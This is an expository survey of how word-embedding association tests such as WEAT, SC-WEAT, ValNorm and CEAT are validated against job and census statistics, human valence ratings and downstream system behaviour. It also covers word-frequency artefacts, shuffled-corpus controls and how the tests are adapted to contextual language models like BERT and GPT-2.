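A score can be statistically significant and still measure the wrong thing, such as a word's topic instead of its pleasantness. To check for this, researchers compare the scores with evidence from outside the vectors. The scores agree well with official statistics and with people's ratings of words, but they predict much less reliably how software built on the vectors behaves.

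### Job and census statistics

In 2017, Caliskan and colleagues applied WEFAT, which compares SC-WEAT effect sizes with real-world numbers, to 50 occupations and 50 androgynous first names. They compared each occupation's GloVe score with the percentage of its US workers in 2015 who were women, and each name's score with the percentage of people with that name in the 1990 census who were women. The correlation was 0.90 for occupations and 0.84 for names.

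They suggest that the correlation was weaker for names because the census data was older. But with only 50 words, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.83 to 0.94 for occupations and 0.73 to 0.91 for names, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

Many official job titles have several words, but each vector stands for a single word. Caliskan and colleagues therefore replaced *chemical engineer* with *engineer*, for example, and dropped titles that had no suitable replacement. This adds some error, since the share of women differs between branches of engineering. The result doesn't depend on one set of vectors, as the occupations' scores from word2vec and GloVe correlate at 0.88 even though the two sets come from different texts.

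A correlation of 0.90 shows that the scores put occupations in nearly the right order. It doesn't show that a score of zero means an equal number of men and women, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The fitted regression line can show which score corresponds to equal numbers. If it passes through 50% women at a score of −0.3, an occupation with that score is balanced in reality, even though its vector leans towards "male".

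The correlation also doesn't show whether the vectors reflect fact or stereotype. Writers may use *she* near *nurse* because most nurses are women, because they assume a nurse is a woman, or both. Occupations where the common belief is wrong would make a better test.

### Valence norms

There are no official statistics on how pleasant words are, so a check on valence scores has to rely on people's judgments. Valence norms are lists of words with average ratings from many people. Four English lists are in common use:

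| Norms | Words | Raters | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellezza, Greenwald and Banaji, 1986 | 399 | College students | Rate each word for pleasantness |
| ANEW, 1999 | 1,034 | Psychology students | Rate each word from 1 to 9 |
| Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert, 2013 | 13,915 | Online workers | Rate each word from 1 to 9 |
| NRC-VAD, 2018 | About 20,000 | Online workers | Pick the highest and lowest of four words |

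*A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reprints the instructions for Warriner's raters, who rated how they felt while reading each word from 1 (happy) to 9 (unhappy). The published scores reverse this scale, so *vacation* has 8.5 and *rapist* has 1.3. These scores are averages, which can hide disagreement. For example, men gave sexual words higher ratings than women did.

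NRC-VAD uses best–worst scaling, which *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) describes. Raters see four words at a time and choose the most and least positive, and a program converts the choices into a score for each word. Raters don't have to decide whether a word deserves a 6 or a 7, which people may judge differently. The current version covers 44,728 terms, according to *Examining Multilingual Emotion Network Topology and Probing Its Underlying Valence-Arousal Structure* (2026).

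How well the lists agree depends on the words. Bellezza's list, ANEW and Warriner's list share 381 words, and their ratings correlate at 0.97 or higher. Warriner's list and NRC-VAD share almost 14,000 words, but their ratings correlate at only 0.86. The lower figure is a more realistic standard for an automatic score on ordinary vocabulary.

### ValNorm

Toney-Wails and Caliskan turned the comparison with human ratings into a standard test, ValNorm:

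1. Take the words in a list of valence norms as target words.
2. Calculate each word's SC-WEAT effect size, using the 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words from the flower and insect test as poles.
3. Calculate the correlation between the effect sizes and the human ratings.

With Bellezza's words, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.88 for seven sets of English vectors from four algorithms and several kinds of text. One of the seven, ConceptNet Numberbatch, had been adjusted to reduce social prejudice, and it still reached 0.86. When Toney-Wails and Caliskan trained vectors on a tenth of a large collection of film and television subtitles, the correlation was only about 0.04 lower than with the full collection. Anyone who trains vectors on their own corpus can run ValNorm before using them to measure valence, and a low correlation is a reason not to trust the scores.

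ValNorm scores correlated more strongly with Bellezza's list than with ANEW or Warriner's list. Toney-Wails and Caliskan suggest this is because Bellezza's list is shorter and was designed to measure valence. Another likely reason is that Bellezza's 1986 study was meant to collect words "high and low in pleasantness", and correlations are higher when words are far apart on the scale. With half the spread in ratings and the same noise in the scores, a correlation of 0.88 would fall to about 0.68.

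The pole words also come from Bellezza's list, and Toney-Wails and Caliskan don't mention removing them from the targets. Using a pole word as a target inflates both its association score and its standard deviation, so the effect on the correlation is hard to predict. It would be safer to leave the pole words out of the targets.

### Seven languages and two centuries

Toney-Wails and Caliskan repeated the test with fastText vectors in seven languages. They translated the poles and used ratings from native speakers of each language:

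| Language | Words | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| English | 381 | 0.87 |
| Chinese | 269 | 0.85 |
| Portuguese | 381 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 381 | 0.83 |
| German | 370 | 0.80 |
| Polish | 375 | 0.79 |
| Turkish | 379 | 0.73 |

Turkish has the lowest correlation, but the vectors may not be the only cause, because its human ratings also agree least with those from the other languages. Among the 143 words in all seven sets of ratings, people agreed most on *terrific*, *loyal* and *humor*. They disagreed most on *execution* and *party*, perhaps because both words have several meanings that don't carry over in translation.

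Toney-Wails and Caliskan tested historical English using a separate set of vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1990. The correlation between their scores and Bellezza's ratings stayed between 0.75 and 0.82, and they conclude that valence norms have been stable for 200 years. This is good evidence about the vocabulary as a whole, but individual words could still have changed. If ten of 380 moderately pleasant or unpleasant words had switched from one pole to the other, the correlation would have fallen by only about 0.04. The earliest vectors cover just 280 of the 399 words, and the missing ones may be those whose use has changed most.

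Toney-Wails and Caliskan contrast this stability with gender stereotypes. They ran three WEATs in the seven languages. Across languages, the effect sizes had a variance of 0.13 for flowers and insects, 0.09 for instruments and weapons, and 0.45 for gender with science and arts. They take this as a sign that people everywhere share the first two associations, while the third depends on culture.

The contrast is probably real but exaggerated. In Polish, the science words leaned towards "female", and most of them are grammatically feminine nouns. When the researchers removed the direction for grammatical gender from the vectors, the result moved back towards the usual stereotype, so some of the variance comes from grammar. The ceiling of 2 on the effect size also limits how much a strong association can vary. But the valence results were consistent despite some poor translations, such as the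 verb for *fly* in the Chinese list of insects and a word for a social club in the list of weapons.

### What a high correlation leaves open about one word

A correlation describes a whole list, and individual words can lie far from the trend. A word's residual is the difference between its actual rating and the rating its score predicts. For a correlation r, the standard deviation of the residuals is √(1 − r²) times that of the ratings. When r is 0.88, this factor is 0.47, so the residuals have nearly half the spread of the ratings.

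Suppose that the ratings on a nine-point scale have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. The residuals then have a standard deviation of about 0.95. If *oncologist* has a score one standard deviation below average, perhaps because it appears in the same texts as *cancer*, its predicted rating is

5 − 0.88 × 2 = 3.2

If people rate it 5.1, the residual is 1.9. Based on its score, the word would be clearly unpleasant, but people find it neutral. If the residuals are normally distributed, about 18 words in a list of 399 will be at least this far off.

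Words near the middle are the hardest to classify. Under the same assumptions, a word with a score half a standard deviation above average has an 18% chance of a below-average rating. When two words are picked at random, the one with the higher score also has the higher rating about 84% of the time. A correlation of 0.88 is therefore strong enough to justify ranking a long list, but weak support for a claim about one word with a moderate score.

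In *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs about People?*, Joseph and Morgan (2020) studied this difference between lists and single words. They surveyed 247 people about identities such as *doctor*, *thug* and *toddler* on 17 dimensions, including goodness, strength, age, gender and race, and compared the answers with several embedding-based measures. Accuracy depended more on the dimension than on the measure, and the embeddings reflected beliefs about gender much better than beliefs about race.

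For single identities, the measures were more accurate when the belief was extreme and when people agreed on it. This limits their use for discovery, because researchers rarely need word vectors to identify such beliefs, for example that people dislike thugs. The scores are least dependable for mild or disputed beliefs, where new information would be most useful.

### Asking a language model for a rating

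Researchers can now ask a language model how pleasant a word is. Martínez, Molero and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions*, gave GPT-4o a nine-point scale with three example words at each end, and requested a rating for each of the words in Warriner's list. Instead of using only the model's top answer, they averaged the possible answers according to the probability that the model gave each one. They compared the results with three sets of human ratings and with four earlier methods:

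| Source of the estimates | Warriner | Glasgow norms | NRC-VAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (Warriner's ratings) | | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Similarity to words in ANEW | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Regression on word2vec vectors | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Word vectors fine-tuned on Warriner's ratings | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on Warriner's ratings | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

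Fine-tuning means further training on examples, here the ratings themselves, so the 0.93 and 0.97 in the first column are not a fair test. On the other two sets, the last three methods are almost equal and agree with the human ratings about as well as Warriner's raters do.

ValNorm's best result is similar, at 0.88, but it comes from 399 words that are easy to tell apart. The regression on word2vec vectors better indicates how well static embeddings can do on ordinary words. It learned from thousands of ratings which directions in the vector space matter, and still reached only 0.84. The SC-WEAT uses a direction defined by 50 words, so it would probably do somewhat worse on the same list.

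GPT-4o can also rate phrases such as *best friend*, which have no vector in most static embeddings. But its ratings have a very different distribution from people's, and Martínez and colleagues recommend using the ranks instead of the raw numbers for some purposes. The norms are public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's repeated answers vary less than the answers of different people, so their variation is a poor guide to how much people disagree. Good results for valence don't guarantee the same for other poles. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), language models generally matched human ratings better for valence than for gender.

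Asking a language model is now the more accurate way to measure a word's valence in general English. It can't replace the SC-WEAT for questions about a particular corpus, such as how one newspaper writes about a politician, because the model's answer doesn't come from that newspaper. Association measures also exist for language models, and Hodel and colleagues validated theirs partly against Bellezza's ratings.

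### Whether scores predict what software does

Many people study associations in word vectors because they worry about the software that uses those vectors. The 2017 paper gives an example from Google Translate, which turned two Turkish sentences with the same gender-neutral pronoun into "He is a doctor" and "She is a nurse". The example shows a stereotype in the translations, but it doesn't show that a WEAT score could have predicted it.

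Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the connection. They distinguish intrinsic measures, such as the WEAT, which use only the vectors, from extrinsic measures, which compare how well a finished system works for different groups. Their experiments had four steps:

1. Train word2vec or fastText vectors and calculate the WEAT effect size.
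2. Train a system on these vectors, keeping the vectors fixed, and measure the gap in its performance between groups.
3. Make the vectors more or less stereotyped, either by removing selected sentences from the training text or by moving selected words closer together or further apart afterwards. Repeat the measurements each time.
4. Calculate the correlation between the effect sizes and the performance gaps.

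One system resolved coreference, working out whom a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a dataset that pairs stereotypical sentences with versions that reverse the stereotype. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician. A biased system makes more mistakes when the pronoun is *she*. The other systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets.

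No pattern held across every combination of task, algorithm and word list, whereas if the WEAT were a good predictor, all of them would show a clear positive correlation. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but not significant with fastText. English hate speech showed no overall relation. For Spanish, the researchers wrote new word lists that balanced grammatical gender and added a test for prejudice against migrants, but they found no overall positive correlation for either women or migrants.

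The English hate speech systems also differed before anyone altered the vectors. With fastText, precision (the share of flagged tweets that really were hate speech) was 10 points higher for tweets about men than for tweets about women. With word2vec vectors from the same tweets, it was 4 points lower for tweets about men. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues conclude that nobody should use the WEAT to measure progress in removing bias from systems. They still consider it a good tool for describing bias in human texts.

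### Do mismatched word lists explain the weak correlations?

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, object that the intrinsic and extrinsic measures were testing different things. WinoBias covers occupations, such as *physician* and *secretary*, while the WEAT lists compared careers with family, and mathematics or science with arts. A system could link *physician* to men even if its vectors did not link *algebra* to men.

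They therefore built new WEAT lists from the test data. For coreference, the targets were the stereotypically male and female jobs in WinoBias, and the poles were *he* and *him* against *she* and *her*. For hate speech, they chose words that were typical of hateful or harmless tweets and of each group. They made 45 versions of the vectors for each comparison and calculated rank correlations:

| Performance gap | WEAT with standard lists | WEAT with matched lists |
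|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

The ranges cover both algorithms and several ways of measuring the gap. Matching the lists changes the relation from almost none to strong for coreference, but has little effect for hate speech.

The small hate speech correlations may not be pure noise. Katô and Miyao predicted that a stronger association between a group and hateful words would make a system flag more of that group's tweets. This should lower precision for the group and raise recall, the share of real hate speech that the system finds. They write that the results don't fit this prediction well, but all eight correlations for precision and recall with the matched lists have the predicted sign. The eight results aren't independent, so they only hint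 at a weak relation. Even the largest, 0.33, would be little use for prediction.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks explain the difference. In WinoBias, the system has to link a pronoun to an occupation, which is almost the same association that the matched WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hate speech depends on the whole message, not just on whether it contains a hateful word.

Their objection is convincing for coreference, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of matching the lists. When they changed the lists for the WEAT, they also changed the words whose vectors they altered. With the matched lists, they moved words like *physician* and *he* together or apart, which directly affects both the WEAT and the coreference system. With the standard lists, they mainly altered words about school subjects, careers and family, which may hardly have changed how the system treats occupations.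 Calculating both WEATs on the same 45 sets of vectors would have separated the two explanations. It is also unclear whether the correlation would be as high across vectors that nobody had altered on purpose.

*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a similar dependence on the data in a language model. An intrinsic measure correlated strongly with the model's behaviour on the same dataset, but showed no correlation (r² = 0.025) when the researchers calculated it on another dataset about gender. This supports the view that mismatches can hide a relation, but it also means a good result on one dataset may not hold on another. The literature review in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes later evidence on language models as mixed too, and *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that an association score can change while behaviour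 stays the same.

A WEAT with matched lists can therefore help explain why a system treats groups differently, if the system's task depends on the same association between words, but it can't replace testing the system. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, coreference systems built on vectors with a matched WEAT score of zero still did better on stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

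## Checking for distortion by word frequency

Scores can match human ratings well across a whole list and still be wrong for rare words. How often a word occurs affects its vector, whatever the word means, and this can distort both the WEAT and the SC-WEAT.

### How frequency gets into a vector

Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated frequency from meaning by splitting one word into several. In a Wikipedia corpus of 482 million words, they replaced about half the occurrences of *squad* with SQUAD_1, a quarter with SQUAD_2, an eighth with SQUAD_3, and so on. They did the same with *lawsuit*, *protestant* and other words. The direction of the vectors changed steadily as the count fell, even though all the versions of a word had nearly the same contexts. Frequent versions also had longer vectors, but the change of direction matters more here because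 cosine similarity ignores length.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) measured how word frequency affects cosines. They sorted Wikipedia's vocabulary into frequency bands and averaged the cosines of 500 random word pairs for each combination of bands. In GloVe, fastText and skip-gram (the version of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word), average cosines were highest between frequent words. In GloVe, words of similar frequency also had fairly high cosines, and words of very different frequency had low ones.

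To check whether the effect arose because frequent words really are closer in meaning, the researchers put all the words of Wikipedia in random order and trained new vectors. Shuffling keeps every word's count but destroys its contexts. The cosines still depended on frequency in all 78 combinations of algorithm and settings.

When skip-gram trains on shuffled text, each frequent word appears near a broad random sample of the vocabulary. All frequent words therefore have nearly the same neighbours and get similar vectors, while a rare word has only a few neighbours, which differ by chance from those of other rare words.

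GloVe's treatment of zero counts probably contributes to its different pattern. Suppose that, in shuffled text, two rare words are expected to occur together 0.01 times. Most such pairs never occur together, and GloVe ignores them. About one pair in a hundred occurs together once, which is 100 times the expected count. By contrast, a rare word and a common word that are expected to occur together 50 times do so about 50 times. GloVe's single-number terms, b_i and b_j, can't produce an excess that appears only when both words are rare, so the vectors have to account for it.

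Rare words' vectors also contain more random error because they are learned from fewer examples. Green, Hobbs and colleagues showed in *Measuring Distances in High Dimensional Spaces* (2025) that such error biases cosine similarity, and they developed a correction. If the error in a word's vector is as long as the true vector and at right angles to both the true vector and the vector it is compared with, a cosine of 0.25 falls to 0.18. If this happened only to the unpleasant words, a neutral target word would appear to lean towards "pleasant" by 0.07.

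### A common name and a rare name

People use positive words more often than negative ones, a tendency that van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, give as a reason to expect trouble with valence tests. Suppose that six of eight pleasant words are frequent, but only two of eight unpleasant ones are. Two names occur in equally friendly contexts, one often and the other seldom. The cosines below are invented and follow the GloVe pattern, so each name is closer to words of similar frequency:

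| | Common name | Rare name |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with each frequent attribute word | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Cosine with each rarer attribute word | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Mean for the pleasant words | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Mean for the unpleasant words | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Association score | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| SC-WEAT effect size | 1.0 | −1.0 |

Both effect sizes are large by the usual benchmarks and have opposite signs, even though writers treat the two names alike. A permutation test gives little protection against this distortion. The one-sided p-value for each name's lean falls from 0.066 with eight words per pole to 0.006 with 16 per pole in the same proportions.

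In a WEAT that compares a group of common names with a group of rare ones, the gap of 0.06 would look like a preference for the common group. If both groups had the same mix of frequencies, the distortion would cancel out. The SC-WEAT has no second group, so only the poles can be balanced by frequency. If half the words in each pole were frequent, both names in the example would score zero.

The distortion differs between algorithms. In skip-gram, rare words don't have especially high cosines with each other, so the common name would lean towards "pleasant" but the rare name might hardly lean at all.

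### Names and prejudice across American cities

Van Loon and colleagues found a case where word frequency could have misled researchers. They collected 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas, mostly from 2010 to 2014. They trained a word2vec model on a mixture of tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately for each area on 500,000 local tweets. For each area, they ran a WEAT with the European American names, African American names and valence words from the 2017 paper, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

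They compared the results with other measures of racial attitudes in the same areas. The table shows how many standard deviations each measure changes when the WEAT result rises by one standard deviation, for each set of regression controls. An asterisk marks p below 0.05.

| Controls in the regression | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
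|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard controls | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Share of Black residents | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Relative frequency of Black names | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

All five associations remain significant under the standard controls, including poverty, education, population density and region, but none does once the regression includes the share of name occurrences that are Black names.

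Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the WEAT was only a noisy measure of how rare Black names were. Where few Black people live, Twitter users mention fewer Black names, and the rarer names lean towards the unpleasant words. The signs in the table support this explanation. Three of the five associations are negative, so areas with more "biased" tweets had less racial resentment and less segregation. This is easier to explain if the WEAT measured how few Black people live in an area than if it measured prejudice.

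The evidence does not fully support the claim that name frequency explains all the correlations. With 214 areas, each coefficient has a margin of error of at least about 0.13, so the remaining 0.10 for explicit bias could reflect a real association or none. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 with each of the three sets of controls, and only its significance changes. Shuffling each area's tweets and repeating the WEAT would test the explanation more directly, because an effect due only to frequency should remain after shuffling.

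### Gender scores in shuffled text

Valentini, Rosati and colleagues ran this kind of test for gender in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2022). They used the standard lists of eight female and eight male words to calculate association scores for 222,144 words from Wikipedia. They then divided the mean score in each frequency band by the standard deviation within that band.

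The most frequent words leaned male on average in both GloVe and skip-gram, and rare words leaned female in GloVe. The researchers then shuffled Wikipedia five times, trained new vectors each time and averaged each word's five scores. The male lean still grew with frequency, and it was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. Rare words still leaned female in GloVe but slightly male in skip-gram.

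No word in shuffled text has a real association with men or women, so the leanings measured there must be artefacts. About 12,000 words in the corpus occur more than 10,000 times. Frequency could therefore explain much of the male majority that vocabulary studies find among common words.

The likely source of the distortion is the difference in word frequency between the poles. *He* occurs 11.8 million times in this corpus and *she* 3.5 million times, and the eight male words together are about three times as frequent as the female ones. The imbalance varies widely between pairs. *Girl* is slightly more common than *boy*, while *his* is almost 1,700 times as common as *hers*.

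In the follow-up, Valentini and colleagues deliberately changed the imbalance. They used only *she* and *he* as poles and deleted random sentences containing *he* until it occurred 10,000 times, while *she* stayed almost as frequent as before. Because the deletions were random, the typical contexts of *he* didn't change. In GloVe, *war* and *battle* then appeared more female than *hostess*, and *lioness* more male than *wrestler*. Frequent words had moved towards the pole word that was now more frequent, and rare words towards the rarer one. Experiments with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*, gave similar results. One-word poles make the effect easy to isolate but probably exaggerate it, since longer lists mix frequent and rare words.

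Researchers studying changes in word meaning had already used shuffled text as a control. According to the *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018), three proposed laws of semantic change held in a shuffled corpus as well as in the real one. One law said that frequent words change at a different rate from rare ones. In response, *Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that the real and random corpora give clearly different results after averaging over several trained models. Anyone who uses this control should therefore train more than one model on each version of the text.

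Quigley (2026) shows a limit of the method in *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, which studies the shape of the vector space, not bias scores. Quigley trained skip-gram and GloVe on 500 million tokens of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies. The GloVe vectors from shuffled text collapsed into a few directions, probably along a curve from rare to frequent words. In the skip-gram vectors from shuffled text, a few words became near neighbours of hundreds of others. In samples of 2,000 words, the best-connected word had about 900 links, compared with 74 in real text.

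The embedding spaces trained on shuffled text are so unlike the originals that an artefact may differ in size between shuffled and real text. The shuffled scores show that frequency alone can produce a pattern, but subtracting them from the real scores would not correct the real scores.

### Counting instead of comparing vectors

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words occur near each other than they would by chance. For a word x and a list of words Y,

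PMI(x, Y) = log [ P(x, Y) / (P(x) P(Y)) ]

where P(x, Y) is the probability that x occurs within a few words of any word in Y. To measure gender, one subtracts the PMI with the male words, B, from the PMI with the female words, A. The word's own frequency cancels, which leaves

log [ P(x | A) / P(x | B) ]

Here P(x | A) is the probability of finding x near a female word. *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts* (Valentini, Rosati and colleagues, 2021) gives *nurse* a value of 1.32 in Wikipedia, which means the word is 3.7 times as likely to appear near a female word as near a male one.

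Suppose that *nurse* accounts for 300 of one million words near female terms and 240 of three million words near male terms. The counts are similar, but the probabilities are 0.0003 and 0.00008, a ratio of 3.75. The 2021 paper gives an approximate standard error for the logarithm of this ratio, the square root of 1/300 + 1/240, or 0.087. The 95% interval for the ratio is therefore 3.2 to 4.4. The formula treats each occurrence as independent, so the interval is too narrow if most occurrences come from a few articles.

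In the shuffled corpora, PMI scores showed no clear dependence on frequency, only a small male lean in every frequency band. On real text, PMI scores matched official statistics about as well as cosine scores did. The correlation with the share of women in each occupation was 0.69 for PMI and 0.71 for both skip-gram and GloVe. The correlation with the share of women among people with each androgynous name was 0.78 for PMI and 0.75 for the other two.

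PMI is noisy for rare words, and it counts only direct neighbours. If *nurses* always appears near *mothers* in a text, but *mothers* isn't on the list, PMI misses the indirect connection between *nurses* and the listed words, while word vectors can pick it up.

This breadth can also bring in irrelevant associations. Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence*, point out that *nurse* and *she* have similar vectors partly because both occur near *midwife*, which by definition applies to any gender. They instead use trained vectors to estimate how often two words occur near each other, which fills in missing counts. Their scores correlated better with US job statistics than cosine-based scores did. Since the estimates come from trained vectors, they should pass the shuffled-text check too.

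### Checks to run

The first three checks work with downloaded vectors. The others need the corpus.

1. **Compare frequencies.** List the count of every target and attribute word. If a download has no counts, use each word's position in the file instead.
2. **Match the lists.** Pair each pleasant word with an unpleasant word of similar frequency, and do the same for the two target groups. Valentini and colleagues suggest matching the average frequencies, but one very common word can dominate an average, so pairing is safer. If the result disappears, check that the new words are still good examples of their categories.
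3. **Add frequency as a covariate.** For a WEAT, fit the regression s(w) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂ log f, where G is 1 for one target group and 0 for the other, and f is the word's count. β₁ estimates the gap between words of equal frequency. This fails if one group contains only common names and the other only rare ones. A straight line may also fit badly, since in the downloaded skip-gram vectors the strong male lean appears only in the 100 most frequent words. For an SC-WEAT, compare the word with others in its frequency band.
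4. **Shuffle the corpus.** Put the words in random order, train several models with the original settings, and repeat the test. On a 16-core desktop computer, the 2022 follow-up needed up to 15 minutes per GloVe iteration on Wikipedia and up to 1.2 hours per pass with skip-gram or fastText.
5. **Split a common word.** If *Emily* occurs 20,000 times and *Lakisha* 500 times, replace 500 random occurrences of *Emily* with an artificial word and retrain, as Wilson and Schakel did with *squad*. The artificial word has *Emily*'s contexts and *Lakisha*'s frequency. If its score is close to *Lakisha*'s, frequency is enough to explain the gap.
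6. **Calculate PMI as well.** If PMI and the cosine disagree about a word, read some of the sentences in which it occurs.

*Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the regression should include frequency. It models how language models choose between two names, using the names' order and their associated gender, age, popularity and race. Popularity contributed more than race, so a study that omitted popularity could have attributed some of its effect to race.

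### When frequency is part of the signal

Removing the effect of frequency may also remove real bias, since names can be rare in a corpus because its writers ignore the people who have them. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, counted how often 3,757 American first names appear in Wikipedia. The median count was 28,455 for white men's names and 1,566 for Black women's names. They also ran the SC-WEAT on the language model BERT. Among names of minority groups, rarer ones scored as less pleasant, with a rank correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. They compare this to people's difficulty in telling apart the faces of groups they seldom see.

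The comparison is suggestive, but cosine is still not a good measure of unfamiliarity. Words get gendered scores even in shuffled text, which describes no one. Valentini and colleagues treat unequal frequency as a separate bias, which researchers can measure by counting. Their approach is better for studying a corpus, because a count of 28,455 against 1,566 is clearer than a score that mixes rare mention with hostile description.

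A stronger objection to the regression is that prejudice may lead writers to mention a group less often. Low frequency would then be partly a result of prejudice, and controlling for it would make the estimate too small. In the Twitter study, though, the share of Black residents accounted for over half the variation in the relative frequency of Black names, so demography was probably the main cause. Reporting estimates with and without the control lets readers judge how much the result depends on this assumption.

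An audit of a program that ranks job applicants by cosine similarity should keep the original scores, since a rare name can lower an applicant's rank whatever the cause. The frequency checks can still help the developers decide what to fix.

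## Applying the tests to language models

A language model such as BERT or GPT-2 computes a new vector for *rose* each time the word occurs, so "a red rose" and "prices rose" give different vectors and may give different scores. The model also processes text in a series of layers, each with its own vector for the word. It breaks uncommon words into pieces and computes a vector for each piece. To run a WEAT or an SC-WEAT, a researcher therefore has to choose which sentences, layer and pieces to use, as well as which words.

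### Neutral sentences

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) in 2019. The test places each target and attribute word in short sentences that add little meaning, such as "This is Katie", "Adam is there", "There is love" and "They are evil". The model turns each sentence into a vector, and the WEAT formula compares these vectors instead of word vectors.

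In seven models, the sentences tended to give more significant results than single words, but smaller effect sizes. This is probably because the permutation test counts each word's nearly identical sentences as separate evidence, as it does with *king* and *King*.

Some results made little sense. The test of mathematics and arts should give similar results to the test of science and arts, but their p-values differed widely in three models, including BERT and GPT. In ELMo, an early language model, the three tests of European and African American names became more significant as the word lists got shorter. The researchers suggest that the template sentences may not be as neutral as they look, or that cosine similarity may not suit these models.

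A sentence's vector reflects the template as well as the word being tested. *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019), by Tan and Celis, therefore uses the vector of the word itself within the sentence. *Mind Your Bias* (2022), a review of these methods, describes this as a way to keep the rest of the sentence from confounding the score. The results still varied between versions of BERT. Of 21 tests on groups defined by both race and gender, 71% were significant in one version and 38% in another.

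### Sampling many contexts

Guo and Caliskan (2020), in *Detecting Emergent Intersectional Biases*, replaced the templates with real sentences. Their Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT) works as follows:

1. Collect sentences that contain each target and attribute word, in this case from 500 million Reddit comments posted in 2014.
2. Choose one sentence at random for each word, and take the word's vector from it.
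3. Calculate the WEAT effect size with these vectors.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and combine the results.

Sampling is necessary because the number of combinations is enormous. With only 20 words and two sentences for each, there are already 2²⁰, or about a million. The combined effect size is a weighted average:

CES = Σ v_i ES_i / Σ v_i, where v_i = 1 / (V_i + σ²)

ES_i is the effect size of sample i, V_i is the variance of the association scores within that sample, and σ² estimates how much the true effect size varies between samples. This is a random-effects model, a method from medicine and psychology for combining studies whose true effects may differ. If σ² is much larger than V_i, all the weights are nearly equal and the result is close to a plain average.

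| Combined effect size | ELMo | BERT | GPT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.40 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.14 |
| Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.56 | 0.94 | 1.12 | −0.27 |
| European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.49 | 0.44 | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| Male and female names, career or family | 1.27 | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.36 |

The p-values for these results are not very informative. In another test of names, BERT had an effect size of only 0.02 but a p-value below 10⁻⁷. The standard error shrinks as the number of samples grows, so almost any average becomes significant with enough samples, even though every sample uses the same words. Five results that were significant with 10,000 samples were not significant with 1,000, although no effect size changed by as much as 0.1. CEAT's p-value therefore can't replace the p-value from an ordinary permutation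 test.

The choice of sentences can change the effect size considerably. When Guo and Caliskan used the same sentences for all four models, BERT's effect size for careers and family fell from 0.92 to 0.41.

They conclude that GPT-2 is the least biased of the four models, and suggest that negative results arise because some words often occur in contexts that contradict the stereotype. But GPT-2 also barely separates flowers from insects, and it places weapons closer than instruments to pleasant words. A model trained on 40 gigabytes of web text very probably learned such common associations, so the measurement may be faulty.

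### Averaging a word's vectors

A simpler approach is to average a word's vectors first and run the ordinary test once. Ono and colleagues took up to 20 Wikipedia sentences for each word, averaged the vectors of the word's pieces within each sentence, and then averaged across the sentences. They followed a 2020 study by Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, which found that bias results were fairly stable with 20, 50 or 100 sentences per word.

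Averaging over sentences before computing the effect size usually gives a larger value than CEAT's method, which averages afterwards. The four flowers and four insects in the earlier example had an effect size of 1.59. If changing the sentence shifts each word's association score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.04, then using one sentence per word widens the spread within each group and lowers the effect size to about 1.17. Averaging over 20 sentences per word mostly cancels the shifts, and the effect size is about 1.55. Effect sizes from the two methods are not directly comparable.

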